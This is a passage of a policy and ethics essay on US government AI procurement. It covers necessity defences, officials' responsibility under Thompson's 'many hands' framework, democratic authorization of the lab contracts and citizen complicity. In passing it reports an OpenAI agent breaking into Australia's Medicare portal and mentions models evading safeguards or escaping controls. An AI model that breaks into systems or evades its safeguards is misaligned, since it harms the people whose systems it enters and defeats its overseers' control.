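If the United States breached a duty of care, it might plead necessity under article 25, arguing that it had to support its labs to keep up with China. This defence is separate from the moral argument about supreme emergency but has similar conditions. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the duty or of the international community.

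The ICJ applied these conditions strictly in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia because it feared for its water supply and environment. The court accepted that these were essential interests, but found that the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. It added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway, because it had helped cause the situation.

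That last condition is an absolute bar in article 25, and it could apply to a state in an AI race. If American support for US labs pushed China to accelerate, and the United States then cited that acceleration to justify the support, it would be relying on a danger it had helped to create. The contribution must be substantial, so a few software contracts would probably not trigger the bar. A national policy of seeking "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance might trigger it, if there was good evidence that China had responded to that policy.

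The rule about other countries' interests is just as hard to satisfy. If the race adds to the chance of human extinction, it endangers every other state's most essential interest. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation for the loss its conduct causes.

### People without a vote

A government's contract with an AI lab can be lawful and still be unfair to the people it endangers. If the AI race ends in catastrophe, a farmer in Peru could die as easily as an American. An American who dislikes the contracts can at least vote against the government that signed them, but the farmer has no vote or representative in the United States and no say in how much danger is acceptable.

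Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Robert Dahl called this probably the best general principle of inclusion we are likely to find. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle, taken literally, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone. American tariffs affect Peruvian farmers, for example, but few people think those farmers should therefore vote for Congress.

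One can reject a worldwide vote and still think that the people with the most at stake deserve some say. A tariff may cost a foreign farmer part of a year's income, but an AI catastrophe could kill the farmer, who has as much to lose as any American. People abroad therefore have a much stronger claim to be heard on AI than on ordinary trade policy.

Governments may favour their own citizens when they share out benefits. The United States, for example, may spend more on its own hospitals than on Peru's. Putting foreigners in danger is harder to justify. A mother may buy shoes only for her own child, but she may not speed past the neighbour's child to reach the shop before it closes. Favouring citizens can justify buying AI that serves them, but it gives little support for exposing foreigners to a catastrophe.

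A better reply is that foreigners also gain from AI. Aircraft occasionally crash on people who never fly, yet we accept flights over their homes, partly because nearly everyone benefits from air travel in some way. If AI cures diseases and makes food cheaper, the benefits to a Peruvian farmer may outweigh the risk.

The relevant comparison, though, is between racing and developing AI more carefully, not between AI and no AI. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so on their scale avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is worth about $13,000 to each person. If racing added that much risk, the earlier arrival of AI would have to be worth more than $13,000 to each of the people it endangers. It might be, for someone whose illness a new drug would cure just in time. It seems unlikely for most people, who would get much the same benefits a little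 later. (The scale is also biased towards Americans, since such valuations usually rise with income.)

Some foreigners take part in the AI industry. Australia has large data centre projects planned with OpenAI and Anthropic, and millions of people abroad use the labs' products. Their governments can bargain with the labs, and they share some responsibility if they encourage the race. But using a chatbot does not mean accepting a risk of catastrophe, particularly when refusing to use it would not reduce the danger.

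Other countries could have a fair say without having a vote. They could have a right to prompt notice of incidents, access to serious risk assessments, and a part in setting the standards that labs must meet. These measures resemble the duties to notify and consult in environmental law. The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026) reports that Albanese asked for something similar when he called for global standards after further breaches, this time of American government websites.

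Some countries would still get far more attention than others. Albanese could telephone Altman to complain, but the leader of a small, poor country might not get a call back. The Australian review recommends encouraging labs to do research and training in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. That could work, but it would bring those activities under Australian jurisdiction, and Australia would then owe countries such as Peru the same care it now wants from the United States.

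## The responsibility of officials who buy from the labs

A state can act only through its officials. Several of them have to act before an American agency can buy an AI model, and each can say that someone else made the real decision.

### Who decides a purchase

Only a contracting officer can bind a federal agency to a contract, and only up to the amount set in the officer's written authority. Other people largely determine what the officer is asked to sign.

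| Role | What they decide | What they can refuse or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Political head, such as the defence secretary | Policy, budgets and staffing | Can stop a programme or, within the law, exclude a supplier |
| Programme office | What the agency needs, and by when | Can leave a product out of its request, or ask for tests before using it |
| Contracting officer | Whether the supplier is fit, and which terms to sign | Can withhold a signature |
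| Tester | Whether the system works well enough for its purpose | Can report failures, but usually cannot veto the purchase |
| Lawyer | Whether the purchase and its terms are lawful | Can object to an unlawful term, but not to a merely unwise one |

These powers are very unequal. A defence secretary can cancel the whole programme, while a contracting officer who refuses to sign may delay a purchase by only a few weeks, until a superior gives the file to a colleague.

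### The finding that a supplier is "responsible"

Before signing a contract, a contracting officer must find that the supplier is "responsible", which in procurement law means fit to receive it. Signing counts as making that finding. These rules are in Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which the Trump administration began rewriting in 2025. The new text, in *FAR Overhaul*, still requires "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics", along with enough money and skill to do the work. The supplier has to demonstrate its fitness, and the officer must find it nonresponsible if the information available doesn't clearly indicate that it is fit.

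Rewriting the regulation could not have abolished the integrity test, because the test rests on a statute, as the Federal Register (2000) noted when an earlier administration tried to define it more fully. The Pentagon put the new wording into force on 17 February 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). The government formally proposed a permanent version in September, and the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) says the government gave no date for a final rule.

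The rewrite did remove one useful power. It deleted a passage telling officers to develop "special standards" of responsibility, with help from specialists, when a purchase needed them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk*, which compares the old and new wording. An officer buying frontier AI might have used that passage to demand proven expertise in safety testing. She can still consider a supplier's safety programmes under the general standards, but only programmes that apply to the goods or services she is buying.

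When an officer judges whether a lab has integrity, the rule lets her consult publications, so she could read about the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The break-in suggests poor control more than dishonesty. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia is more relevant to integrity, and she should ask the company about it. But a single late disclosure followed by an apology would probably not justify finding that OpenAI lacks integrity.

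The finding does not formally apply to other transaction agreements, the form the Pentagon used for its 2025 prototypes. An agency that orders from GSA's lists can generally rely on GSA's earlier finding. The official who orders a model may therefore never have asked whether its maker is fit to supply it.

### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" and rejected the two usual solutions.

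The hierarchical solution is to blame the person at the top of the chain of command. But a secretary cannot control everything that thousands of subordinates do. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that when leaders publicly "take responsibility", they typically suffer few consequences, and the search for others at fault often stops. The collective solution is to blame the whole organization. This makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, and either way it fails to distinguish a tester who warned of a fault from the manager who ignored the warning.

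Thompson proposes instead that officials are personally responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also recommends describing the outcome precisely. After an oil spill, it is much easier to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well than who caused the environmental damage. Likewise, no contracting officer caused the AI race, but one may have signed a contract without asking for the lab's test results.

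Thompson admits that, under this approach, the blame individuals deserve after an organizational disaster may add up to much less than the harm. He therefore wants organizations to appoint overseers with a specific duty to look for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but people who know an organization well often depend on it.

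### Contracts before tests at the Pentagon

The Pentagon already had an office of roughly this kind. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether major weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions, and reports to both the secretary and Congress. In May 2025, shortly before the Pentagon signed with the four labs, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work there, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year and help get equipment to troops faster.

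Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself". She said testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the four awards. She thought the labs' models would probably fall short of the normal standard for critical military work, based on the published evaluations. She also pointed to Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions, as evidence that a company can easily alter what its model says.

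Khlaaf accepts that some experiments and research projects don't need such checks. A defender of the contracts could say that they paid for prototypes, and that building a prototype is a way to find out whether something works. That is a good reason to sign a contract before testing is complete, but not to use the system before then. The Pentagon's announcement referred to "critical national security challenges", which suggested more than a laboratory trial.

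The testing office mainly tests how systems perform in use, so even at full strength it would probably not have audited how the labs develop their next models. The cut therefore matters more for the safety of military AI than for risk from the AI race. But if testers miss a fault because they have too few staff, much of the responsibility belongs to Hegseth, who had the power to keep the office large enough and gave speed as a reason for shrinking it.

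### The health department's award to Anthropic

The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic's one-dollar offer. On 19 October 2026, twelve days before that deal was due to end, the department announced that it planned to buy Claude without an open competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the department wanted a "limited continuity of services award" while it prepared a competition among suppliers, and it said that only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis.

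Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She said that the services it listed were fairly general, and that if switching was too painful or expensive, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings. She added that it was not normal to justify a contract by saying, "This is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going."

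She is right about the list, since several other chatbots can summarize a document. The department's stronger argument was that it needed to continue "the existing Claude deployment". Only Claude can meet that need, but that is because the department defined the need as keeping Claude. The department could evidently change suppliers when it had to. After Trump banned Anthropic, the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini.

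Still, a short extension is a reasonable way to avoid cutting off thousands of employees, and the planned competition would let the department buy from several suppliers. A week after the notice, GSA announced its new discount agreement with Anthropic. Wilkinson reports that the agreement had no minimum purchase, so the department may no longer have needed a separate award. There has been no public confirmation that it made one.

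The decision also might not belong to one person. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains that under rules proposed in June, contracting officers at most civilian agencies could approve sole-source awards only up to $900,000, while those at the Pentagon could approve up to $10 million. The health department's officer would need someone else's approval for a sole-source award above $900,000.

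### Four excuses

Suppose a contracting officer has twelve days to keep a chatbot running, and a senior defence official chooses which labs receive $200 million agreements. Both later hear that they helped sustain a dangerous race, and they offer the usual excuses.

If the contracting officer had refused, someone else would probably have signed. Thompson replies that if this excuses her, it equally excuses the colleague who would have replaced her, and the next one, until nobody is responsible. Still, refusing would have achieved little, which is a reason to blame her less. The same excuse is less likely to be true of the defence official, because few people held his power and another might have chosen differently. A better excuse is that someone worse would have taken the job. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 article, Thompson considers Kurt Gerstein,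 who stayed on as a Nazi officer to prevent a replacement from doing more harm. An official can use this defence only if she uses her position to make the purchase safer.

The contracting officer cannot say she only advised, because her signature completes the purchase. That excuse may help the lawyer who checked the terms. If the defence official only recommended the labs to the secretary, his responsibility depends on how much influence he had. An adviser whose recommendations the secretary always accepts has in effect made the decision.

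The contracting officer's best excuse is that she followed policy. She did not choose to adopt AI across the government, and she may have had no authority to reject a term that her department required. But policy rarely forbids her from asking questions, and she is the one who decides whether a contractor is responsible. The defence official helped write the policy, so he can hardly use it as an excuse. Policies can also conflict. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk.

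Officials who say they followed policy often add that they had no choice. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, but we should judge him by the options he had. With twelve days left, the contracting officer had few good options. Whoever introduced Claude in 2025 without planning how to stop using it bears more of the responsibility for the department's dependence.

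Whether "I could not have known" excuses each of them depends on what that person could reasonably have found out. According to a review of Thompson's book *Restoring Responsibility*, he would judge low-level officials by what an average official could accomplish in the circumstances. An average contracting officer cannot work out whether a model is misaligned, but she can read a lab's risk report and ask a specialist about it. Thompson requires an executive to foresee that mistakes of a certain kind are likely, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish quickly, but not to foresee the exact mistake. The defence official knew about those incentives, and his contracts entitled the Pentagon to the labs' own forecasts of danger. If he also supported cutting the testing office, he is partly responsible for his own ignorance.

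The contracting officer deserves little or no blame for the risks of the AI race, though she may deserve some for a careless finding. The defence official has much less excuse, but he is an accomplice only if the labs act wrongly and his purchases help them do it.

### Following lawful policy

Many people would say that neither official should have consulted their own conscience. Voters choose politicians, politicians set policy, and officials carry it out if it is lawful. Dobel observes in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* that liberal and democratic theorists developed their ideas largely in opposition to government, and so were reluctant to grant officials discretion. There is good reason for that reluctance, because if an officer who fears AI may block a purchase on moral grounds, one who thinks the fear is silly may approve a purchase from a lab with a terrible safety record.

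Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) criticizes the idea that a professional role can make a wrong act right. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king, then beheaded him, and later executed the revolution's successive enemies. Sanson could say that he was not killing people but performing the duties of an executioner. Applbaum answers that Sanson was still killing people, however else his work was described, and needed a reason good enough to justify that.

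By the same argument, an official who helps a lab endanger the public cannot justify the help by calling it "meeting a requirement". But Applbaum's argument doesn't show that officials should ignore democratic decisions. An elected government's authority can itself be a good moral reason for officials to carry out a policy they dislike. This reason is especially strong when informed people disagree, as they do about the AI race, and weaker when officials have misled the public or the danger is plain.

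A contracting officer should therefore usually carry out a lawful purchase that she merely thinks is unwise. But she should not sign if she doesn't believe the supplier is responsible, because the finding that it is responsible is her own judgment, and its truth doesn't depend on who won an election.

### Dirty hands

A senior official might admit that the purchase wrongs people and still believe he has to make it. Michael Walzer discusses this kind of choice in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), where he imagines a good candidate who can win an election only by promising a dishonest local boss control of school construction contracts. Walzer thinks the candidate may be right to make the deal, if enough depends on his winning, but that he still does wrong and should feel guilty. A common objection is that guilt makes no sense if the act was right on balance. Walzer answers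 that a moral rule still has force when there is good reason to break it, much as a promise still matters when an emergency prevents you from keeping it.

If the defence official honestly and reasonably believes that refusing to buy would leave the country in much greater danger, he may have dirty hands in this sense. He then owes the public an explanation and should reduce the harm where he can.

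In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) complains that writing on dirty hands tends to portray a lonely leader agonizing over a decision. In a large department, the secretary may assume that the experts have weighed the danger, while the experts assume that the secretary has, so nobody feels guilty about a choice they think someone else made.

### What an official with doubts can do

The easiest step for an officer is to record her doubt. The contract file must contain the documents that support the finding that the lab is a responsible contractor, and she can add a dated note saying which tests she asked for and who declined them. Thompson criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for writing that "information was not shared" without saying who failed to share it, which made it harder to know which jobs to redesign. A note would help a later inquiry avoid that problem,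 but it does little to reduce the danger if the officer never shows it to anyone.

A programme office can also make a successful test a condition of using the system, and a contracting officer can ask the lab about its past incidents. Under the revised Part 9, the contracting officer may find a supplier nonresponsible if it fails to provide requested information after a chance to correct the omission. The health department's officer could also have sought conditions, such as limiting the extension to a few months and requiring Anthropic to help move the department's work to another supplier. The coming competition is a better time to ask for an outside audit, because several labs will want the business and the department will be freer to refuse them.

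Federal law generally protects civilian employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. A contracting officer told to sign without clear evidence that the lab is a responsible contractor could rely on this protection. An officer who objects only because she thinks the AI race is immoral probably could not, and should ask her superior to assign the contract to another officer.

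A contracting officer who resigns rarely changes the purchase, and her department loses someone who asked awkward questions. A senior official's resignation can matter more, provided he explains it. Joseph Rotblat had to hide his reasons when he left the atomic bomb project, so his colleagues could not learn from them.

Disclosure carries the most risk for the official. American whistleblower law protects most civilian employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Reporting a suppressed test that showed a model had escaped its controls might well qualify. A general fear of the AI race is probably not specific enough, and the law doesn't usually protect mere disagreement with a lawful policy. An official with classified evidence can take it to an inspector general, but giving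 it to a reporter would probably be a crime.

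## Whether executive AI deals carry democratic authorization

An official who defers to elected leaders when she signs an AI contract is relying on democratic authorization. Under democratic authorization, an official's act counts as done in the citizens' name. If American voters authorized the AI deals of 2025 and 2026, they did so through a long chain of decisions, and few of the people who made them were thinking about frontier AI labs.

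### From the ballot to the contract

The chain of authorization behind the Pentagon's first agreements with the labs begins with the election of November 2024. The winning party's platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development, but did not mention contracts with the labs. Congress sets defence policy and recommends how much to spend in an authorization act, then provides the money in an appropriation act. The president and the defence secretary decide what to buy, their staff choose a form of contract, and an officer signs it.

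| Step | Who decides | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters | Briefly, in the winning party's platform |
| Authorization act | Congress and the president | In many provisions, mostly about how the military uses AI |
| Appropriation act | Congress and the president | In some named programmes, but much of the money is general |
| Policy | President and defence secretary | Prominently, in orders to adopt AI quickly |
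| Form of contract | Agency | Nowhere, since the same forms cover many other products |
| Award | Authorized officer | In the choice of lab, price and terms |

Congress can fund AI by name. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes how the targeting system Maven grew from a pilot into a "program of record" with its own money in the defence budget. Research money often gives officials more discretion. The Senate's draft for the coming year includes $203 billion for research, development and testing, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The four lab agreements of 2025, at their ceiling of $400 million a year, would take up about 0.2 per cent of that. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that an agency may generally divide a lump sum from Congress as it thinks best within the purposes of the law, even if committee reports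 were more specific.

Congress had even less influence than usual over military spending in the summer of 2025. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, fiscal year 2025 was the first that the military spent entirely under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely extends earlier funding.

Since then the executive has expanded the programme mostly on its own authority. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

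### Which checks fall away

Using other transaction agreements for the 2025 prototypes removed some of the usual checks. Congress created these agreements in 1989 as a pilot to help the military work with universities and other newcomers. Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Toh and Ayoub report that most of the money has gone to big, established defence contractors, because the law defines a "nontraditional" contractor so broadly that these companies often qualify.

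These agreements are exempt from the statutes that require competition for ordinary contracts, though officials must still hold a competition where practicable. They are also exempt from a 1962 law that makes contractors certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep prices down. An ordinary contract might not have required that certification either, since Congress has exempted commercial products from the law.

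Congress can miss a large programme if the Pentagon buys it in pieces. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees thirty days before using this authority for a prototype project it expects to cost more than $500 million. If the Pentagon treated the four $200 million agreements as separate projects, it did not have to notify the committees, even though their combined cost could exceed $500 million.

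A company that loses an ordinary federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. The office generally won't review awards of other transaction agreements, except to decide whether the agency was entitled to use that form, and federal judges have disagreed about when courts can intervene. Taxpayers can't challenge either kind of contract, because under *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923) paying federal tax doesn't entitle someone to sue over how the government spends it, with a narrow exception for spending on religion. Taxpayers also had little information about the four agreements, whose text became public only through a freedom-of-information suit.

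The dollar deals avoided scrutiny in a different way. GSA's power to buy for other agencies dates from a 1949 statute, and it runs a "schedule", a catalogue of approved suppliers from which agencies can order. Agencies normally have to compare several suppliers for a large order, but in August 2025 they could place an order of up to $10,000 with any supplier on the schedule. A $1 order is far below that limit and nearly every other threshold at which federal law requires competition or publicity. Congress set these thresholds on the sensible assumption that a cheap purchase is a minor one, but that assumption fails when a lab offers an introductory price to a whole department.

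### What Congress has decided

Congress has made many decisions about military AI but few about how the labs develop it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law about five months after the Pentagon signed with the four labs. Section 1533 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028, by which time the labs will have replaced today's models several times. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Systems still purely in research or testing are excluded, so a prototype could escape assessment until the Pentagon puts it into operation.

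Section 1535 comes closer to addressing the risks of an AI race. It orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and to send Congress by 31 January 2027 a policy for governing such systems and reducing their risks. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and at the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that it had met. Congress also asked how the Pentagon should prepare for artificial general intelligence without asking whether the Pentagon's suppliers should be hurrying to build it.

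The Senate and House versions of the fiscal 2027 act both deal with autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the Senate committee's text would require operators to be able to supervise and stop a system, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of this language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. The text relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check these systems, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

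The looser House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, including procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the House is generally friendlier to industry and the Senate is more inclined to impose reporting requirements, some of which would restrict officials' travel until they met set objectives.

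Neither version had become law by mid-November. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in a closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked that bill on 14 July over the war with Iran, CBS News reported. Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it, also over the war, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. On 17 November Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

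The spending bills were unfinished too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), dated 15 November, was a draft for the committee to debate and amend. It would provide about $1.07 trillion and add some requirements to report to Congress. House Appropriations Committee Democrats complain that the House majority's bill would let Hegseth cut $1 billion from across the department, on the assumption that AI tools will save the money. If they are right, the bill would give the secretary more discretion partly because of expected savings from AI.

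The proposal most relevant to how labs develop their models is an October 2026 bill from senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), how they secure their models, and when a model has evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. The companies would have to confirm this information at least every 90 days, report security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours of discovery, and report worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material.

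The Pentagon would have learned from such reports about the kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI took months to disclose in 2026. But the bill offers labs only voluntary guidance on what to do about it, and the Pentagon could keep buying from a lab it knew was cutting corners. The bill might not even cover the 2025 agreements, if its $100 million threshold refers to money spent rather than the contract ceiling. It would not cover GSA's dollar deals.

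### What the public knew and wanted

Polls show that most Americans want more caution on AI. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 58 per cent of adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, while 21 per cent worried more that it would regulate too much. Gallup found that spring that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, which states that "speed wins", is hard to reconcile with these views.

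Still, people can tell a pollster they want safety without giving anything up. Those pollsters didn't ask people to accept a Chinese lead in return. They also didn't mention government contracts, and someone who wants strict rules could also want ChatGPT in every federal office.

The midterm elections of November 2026 are better evidence, because voters had to choose. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, found that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favoured safety did well, but judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local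 races and ballot measures. Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

So voters cared about AI, but there is little sign that they cared about what AI the government was buying. Even if some did, they had only one vote to cover that, the Iran war, the economy and everything else. Their representatives face the same problem when one bill covers many issues. A Democrat who voted against the defence bill because of Iran also voted against whatever AI safeguards it contained, so that vote doesn't show what they thought about AI.

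### Three standards of authorization

On a formal view, an official acts in the people's name if the people's representatives gave the official the power to act and the official stayed within it. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin described this view in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) and criticized it for ignoring everything that happens between the grant of authority and the moment when voters can take it back. The AI deals do well by this standard because Congress lawfully delegated the power to buy prototypes and the power to set prices for other agencies. It would be unreasonable to expect Congress to vote on every chatbot. But although the formal view is a good test of legality, it is a weak test of whether anyone consented, because it makes no distinction between a general grant of money for research and a debate and vote on whether to buy from labs that warn of catastrophe.

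In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives without having to answer to them, even if that person is kind. Elections don't fully solve the problem, because a majority can also dominate. Citizens must therefore be able to contest government decisions. They need to know the reasons, have a way to object, and get a hearing from somebody who might change the decision. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit adds the tough-luck test. When a decision goes against you, you should be able to put it down to bad luck, not to the will of people who have power over you.

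The Pentagon agreements do badly by this standard. A citizen who opposed them in July 2025 could not read them, could not sue and had no official forum in which to object. She could write to her representative, who might not have seen them either. Toh and Ayoub argue that Congress has few incentives to challenge the executive on military matters and often lacks the information and expertise to do it well. Some military secrets are necessary, and the press and the courts did eventually reveal most of the story, but only long after the contracts had begun. A citizen who did not know about the dispute at the time can hardly regard losing it as bad luck.

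The dollar deals do better because GSA announced them, published the prices and let each agency decide whether to order. GSA also narrowed its AI contract clause in response to objections, which is roughly how Pettit thinks contestation should work, though the most effective objectors came from industry.

A deliberative standard is harder to meet. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that citizens and officials owe one another reasons they could all accept. One could extend this to require that representatives or voters openly approve the risk itself when a decision carries a grave risk for everyone. Austria, for example, held a referendum in 1978 on whether to start its first nuclear power station, which was already built. Just over half of the voters said no, and the station never opened.

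The United States has held no comparable vote on the AI race, in Congress or anywhere else, so all the deals seem to fail the deliberative standard. But a referendum on a purchase would be the wrong remedy. The risk from developing AI competitively is what needs approval, and a one-dollar licence for ChatGPT adds almost nothing to that risk. If Congress had debated the race and voted to accept the danger, that decision could have authorized the purchases. If it had voted to slow the race down, they might still be lawful, provided they came with suitable conditions.

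| Standard | Defence prototype agreement | One-dollar deal |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Passes, if officials kept to the statute | Passes |
| Pettit's | Mostly fails, because few people could see or challenge it | Passes in part, because the terms were public |
| Deliberative | Fails if it supports a race whose risk nobody approved | Fails only if such a small deal counts as support |

Pettit's standard seems the most useful of the three for judging purchases. It separates deals that citizens could see and question from those they could not, and a government could meet it without holding a referendum. The deliberative standard better suits the larger question of whether to race.

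### A dilemma for critics of the deals

Critics of the deals often make two complaints that are in tension: that ordinary Americans had no real say in the contracts, and that those Americans share responsibility for them.

Suppose a housing cooperative's elected treasurer hires a roofer known for dropping tiles on passers-by. If the members read about his accidents and voted to hire him, the treasurer had proper authority, and the members must answer for the danger. If the treasurer hired him under an obscure rule and told nobody, the members can fairly deny responsibility, but the treasurer had no right to put people at risk in their name. Consulting the members more gives the treasurer more authority, but it also makes it harder for them to disclaim responsibility.

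Defenders of the deals face the same problem. If they say that Congress lawfully delegated the power to buy AI, they can't easily claim that citizens have nothing to do with what the government bought. Anyone judging the deals has to apply the same standard of authorization to the government's authority and to citizens' responsibility.

Authorization comes in degrees, so the dilemma is less strict than it looks. It may take a great deal of consent to justify exposing people to a risk of catastrophe, but much less to make someone partly responsible for that risk. Weak authorization could therefore leave citizens with some responsibility without making the deals legitimate.

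A different reply is that citizens are responsible for tolerating weak oversight. Suppose the cooperative's treasurer has signed contracts alone for years, and the members have never asked to see the accounts. The members were careless in letting the treasurer choose the roofer without supervision, but that is a smaller fault than choosing him themselves. This reply escapes the dilemma because the members' responsibility comes from the weakness of their control.

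The reply works only for people who could have known about the weakness and done something about it. In the summer of 2025, hardly any American outside government could have known what the Pentagon had agreed with the labs. Ignorance has become a weaker excuse since then because of the published contracts and the court cases over Anthropic. But a senator on the armed services committee still has far more power than a voter. The senator can demand a contract or propose a notice requirement, while the voter can write a letter and cast a single vote that covers every issue. Most of the blame for lax oversight therefore belongs to Congress, and voters who did write to object have not tolerated it.

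When a government hides its contracts, some of the responsibility for them shifts from citizens to the officials who kept the secret, because those officials decided for everyone and left nobody able to object.

The Congress elected in November will have a chance to do better when the Pentagon's report on advanced AI comes due on 31 January 2027, a few weeks after members take their seats. They can ask for the report, publish what they safely can, and hold hearings on the labs that the Pentagon pays. If they never ask for it and voters don't question why, both will find it harder to say that the executive acted without them.

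## Whether citizens are complicit in what their state buys

Even if Congress had debated and approved every AI contract, an individual American could still say that their one vote among tens of millions made no difference to what the government bought. Philosophers disagree about how good an excuse this is. Eric Beerbohm thinks democratic citizens can be accomplices in their government's injustices. Avia Pasternak and Anna Stilz think citizens can owe a share of the cost of repairing a state's wrongs even when they are blameless. Holly Lawford-Smith thinks ordinary citizens are generally not culpable. This debate usually concerns unjust wars and historical wrongs such as colonialism, which differ from AI spending in several ways.

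### Voters as accessories

Beerbohm's *In Our Name* (2012) starts from the voter's causal role. One vote almost never decides an election, but it changes the tally, and a large majority may let a president claim a mandate. Each voter therefore plays a small part in what the government later does. Voters who deliberately act together to bring about an injustice are "coprincipals", meaning they are among the wrongdoers. Few voters want injustice, though. More often they choose a representative who later acts unjustly. Beerbohm calls these voters accessories because they sponsored the use of power that produced the injustice.

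Citizens who vote against an unjust representative do not cause the wrong, but in Beerbohm's view they still bear some responsibility because they support the institutions in which the representative works and benefit from them. People who do not vote can become accessories by failing to help reform those institutions. Beerbohm advises citizens to reduce their "complicity footprint" by working out some basic principles of justice, testing them against opposing arguments and protesting when the government violates them.

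The review of *In Our Name* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that voters can know little about what their representatives will do, because nobody can tell on election day which decisions the winner will face, or about what they go on to do, because much of it happens in committees or private bargaining. The review also raises the concern that people who focus on their own contribution to wrongdoing may care more about being blameless than about improving institutions.

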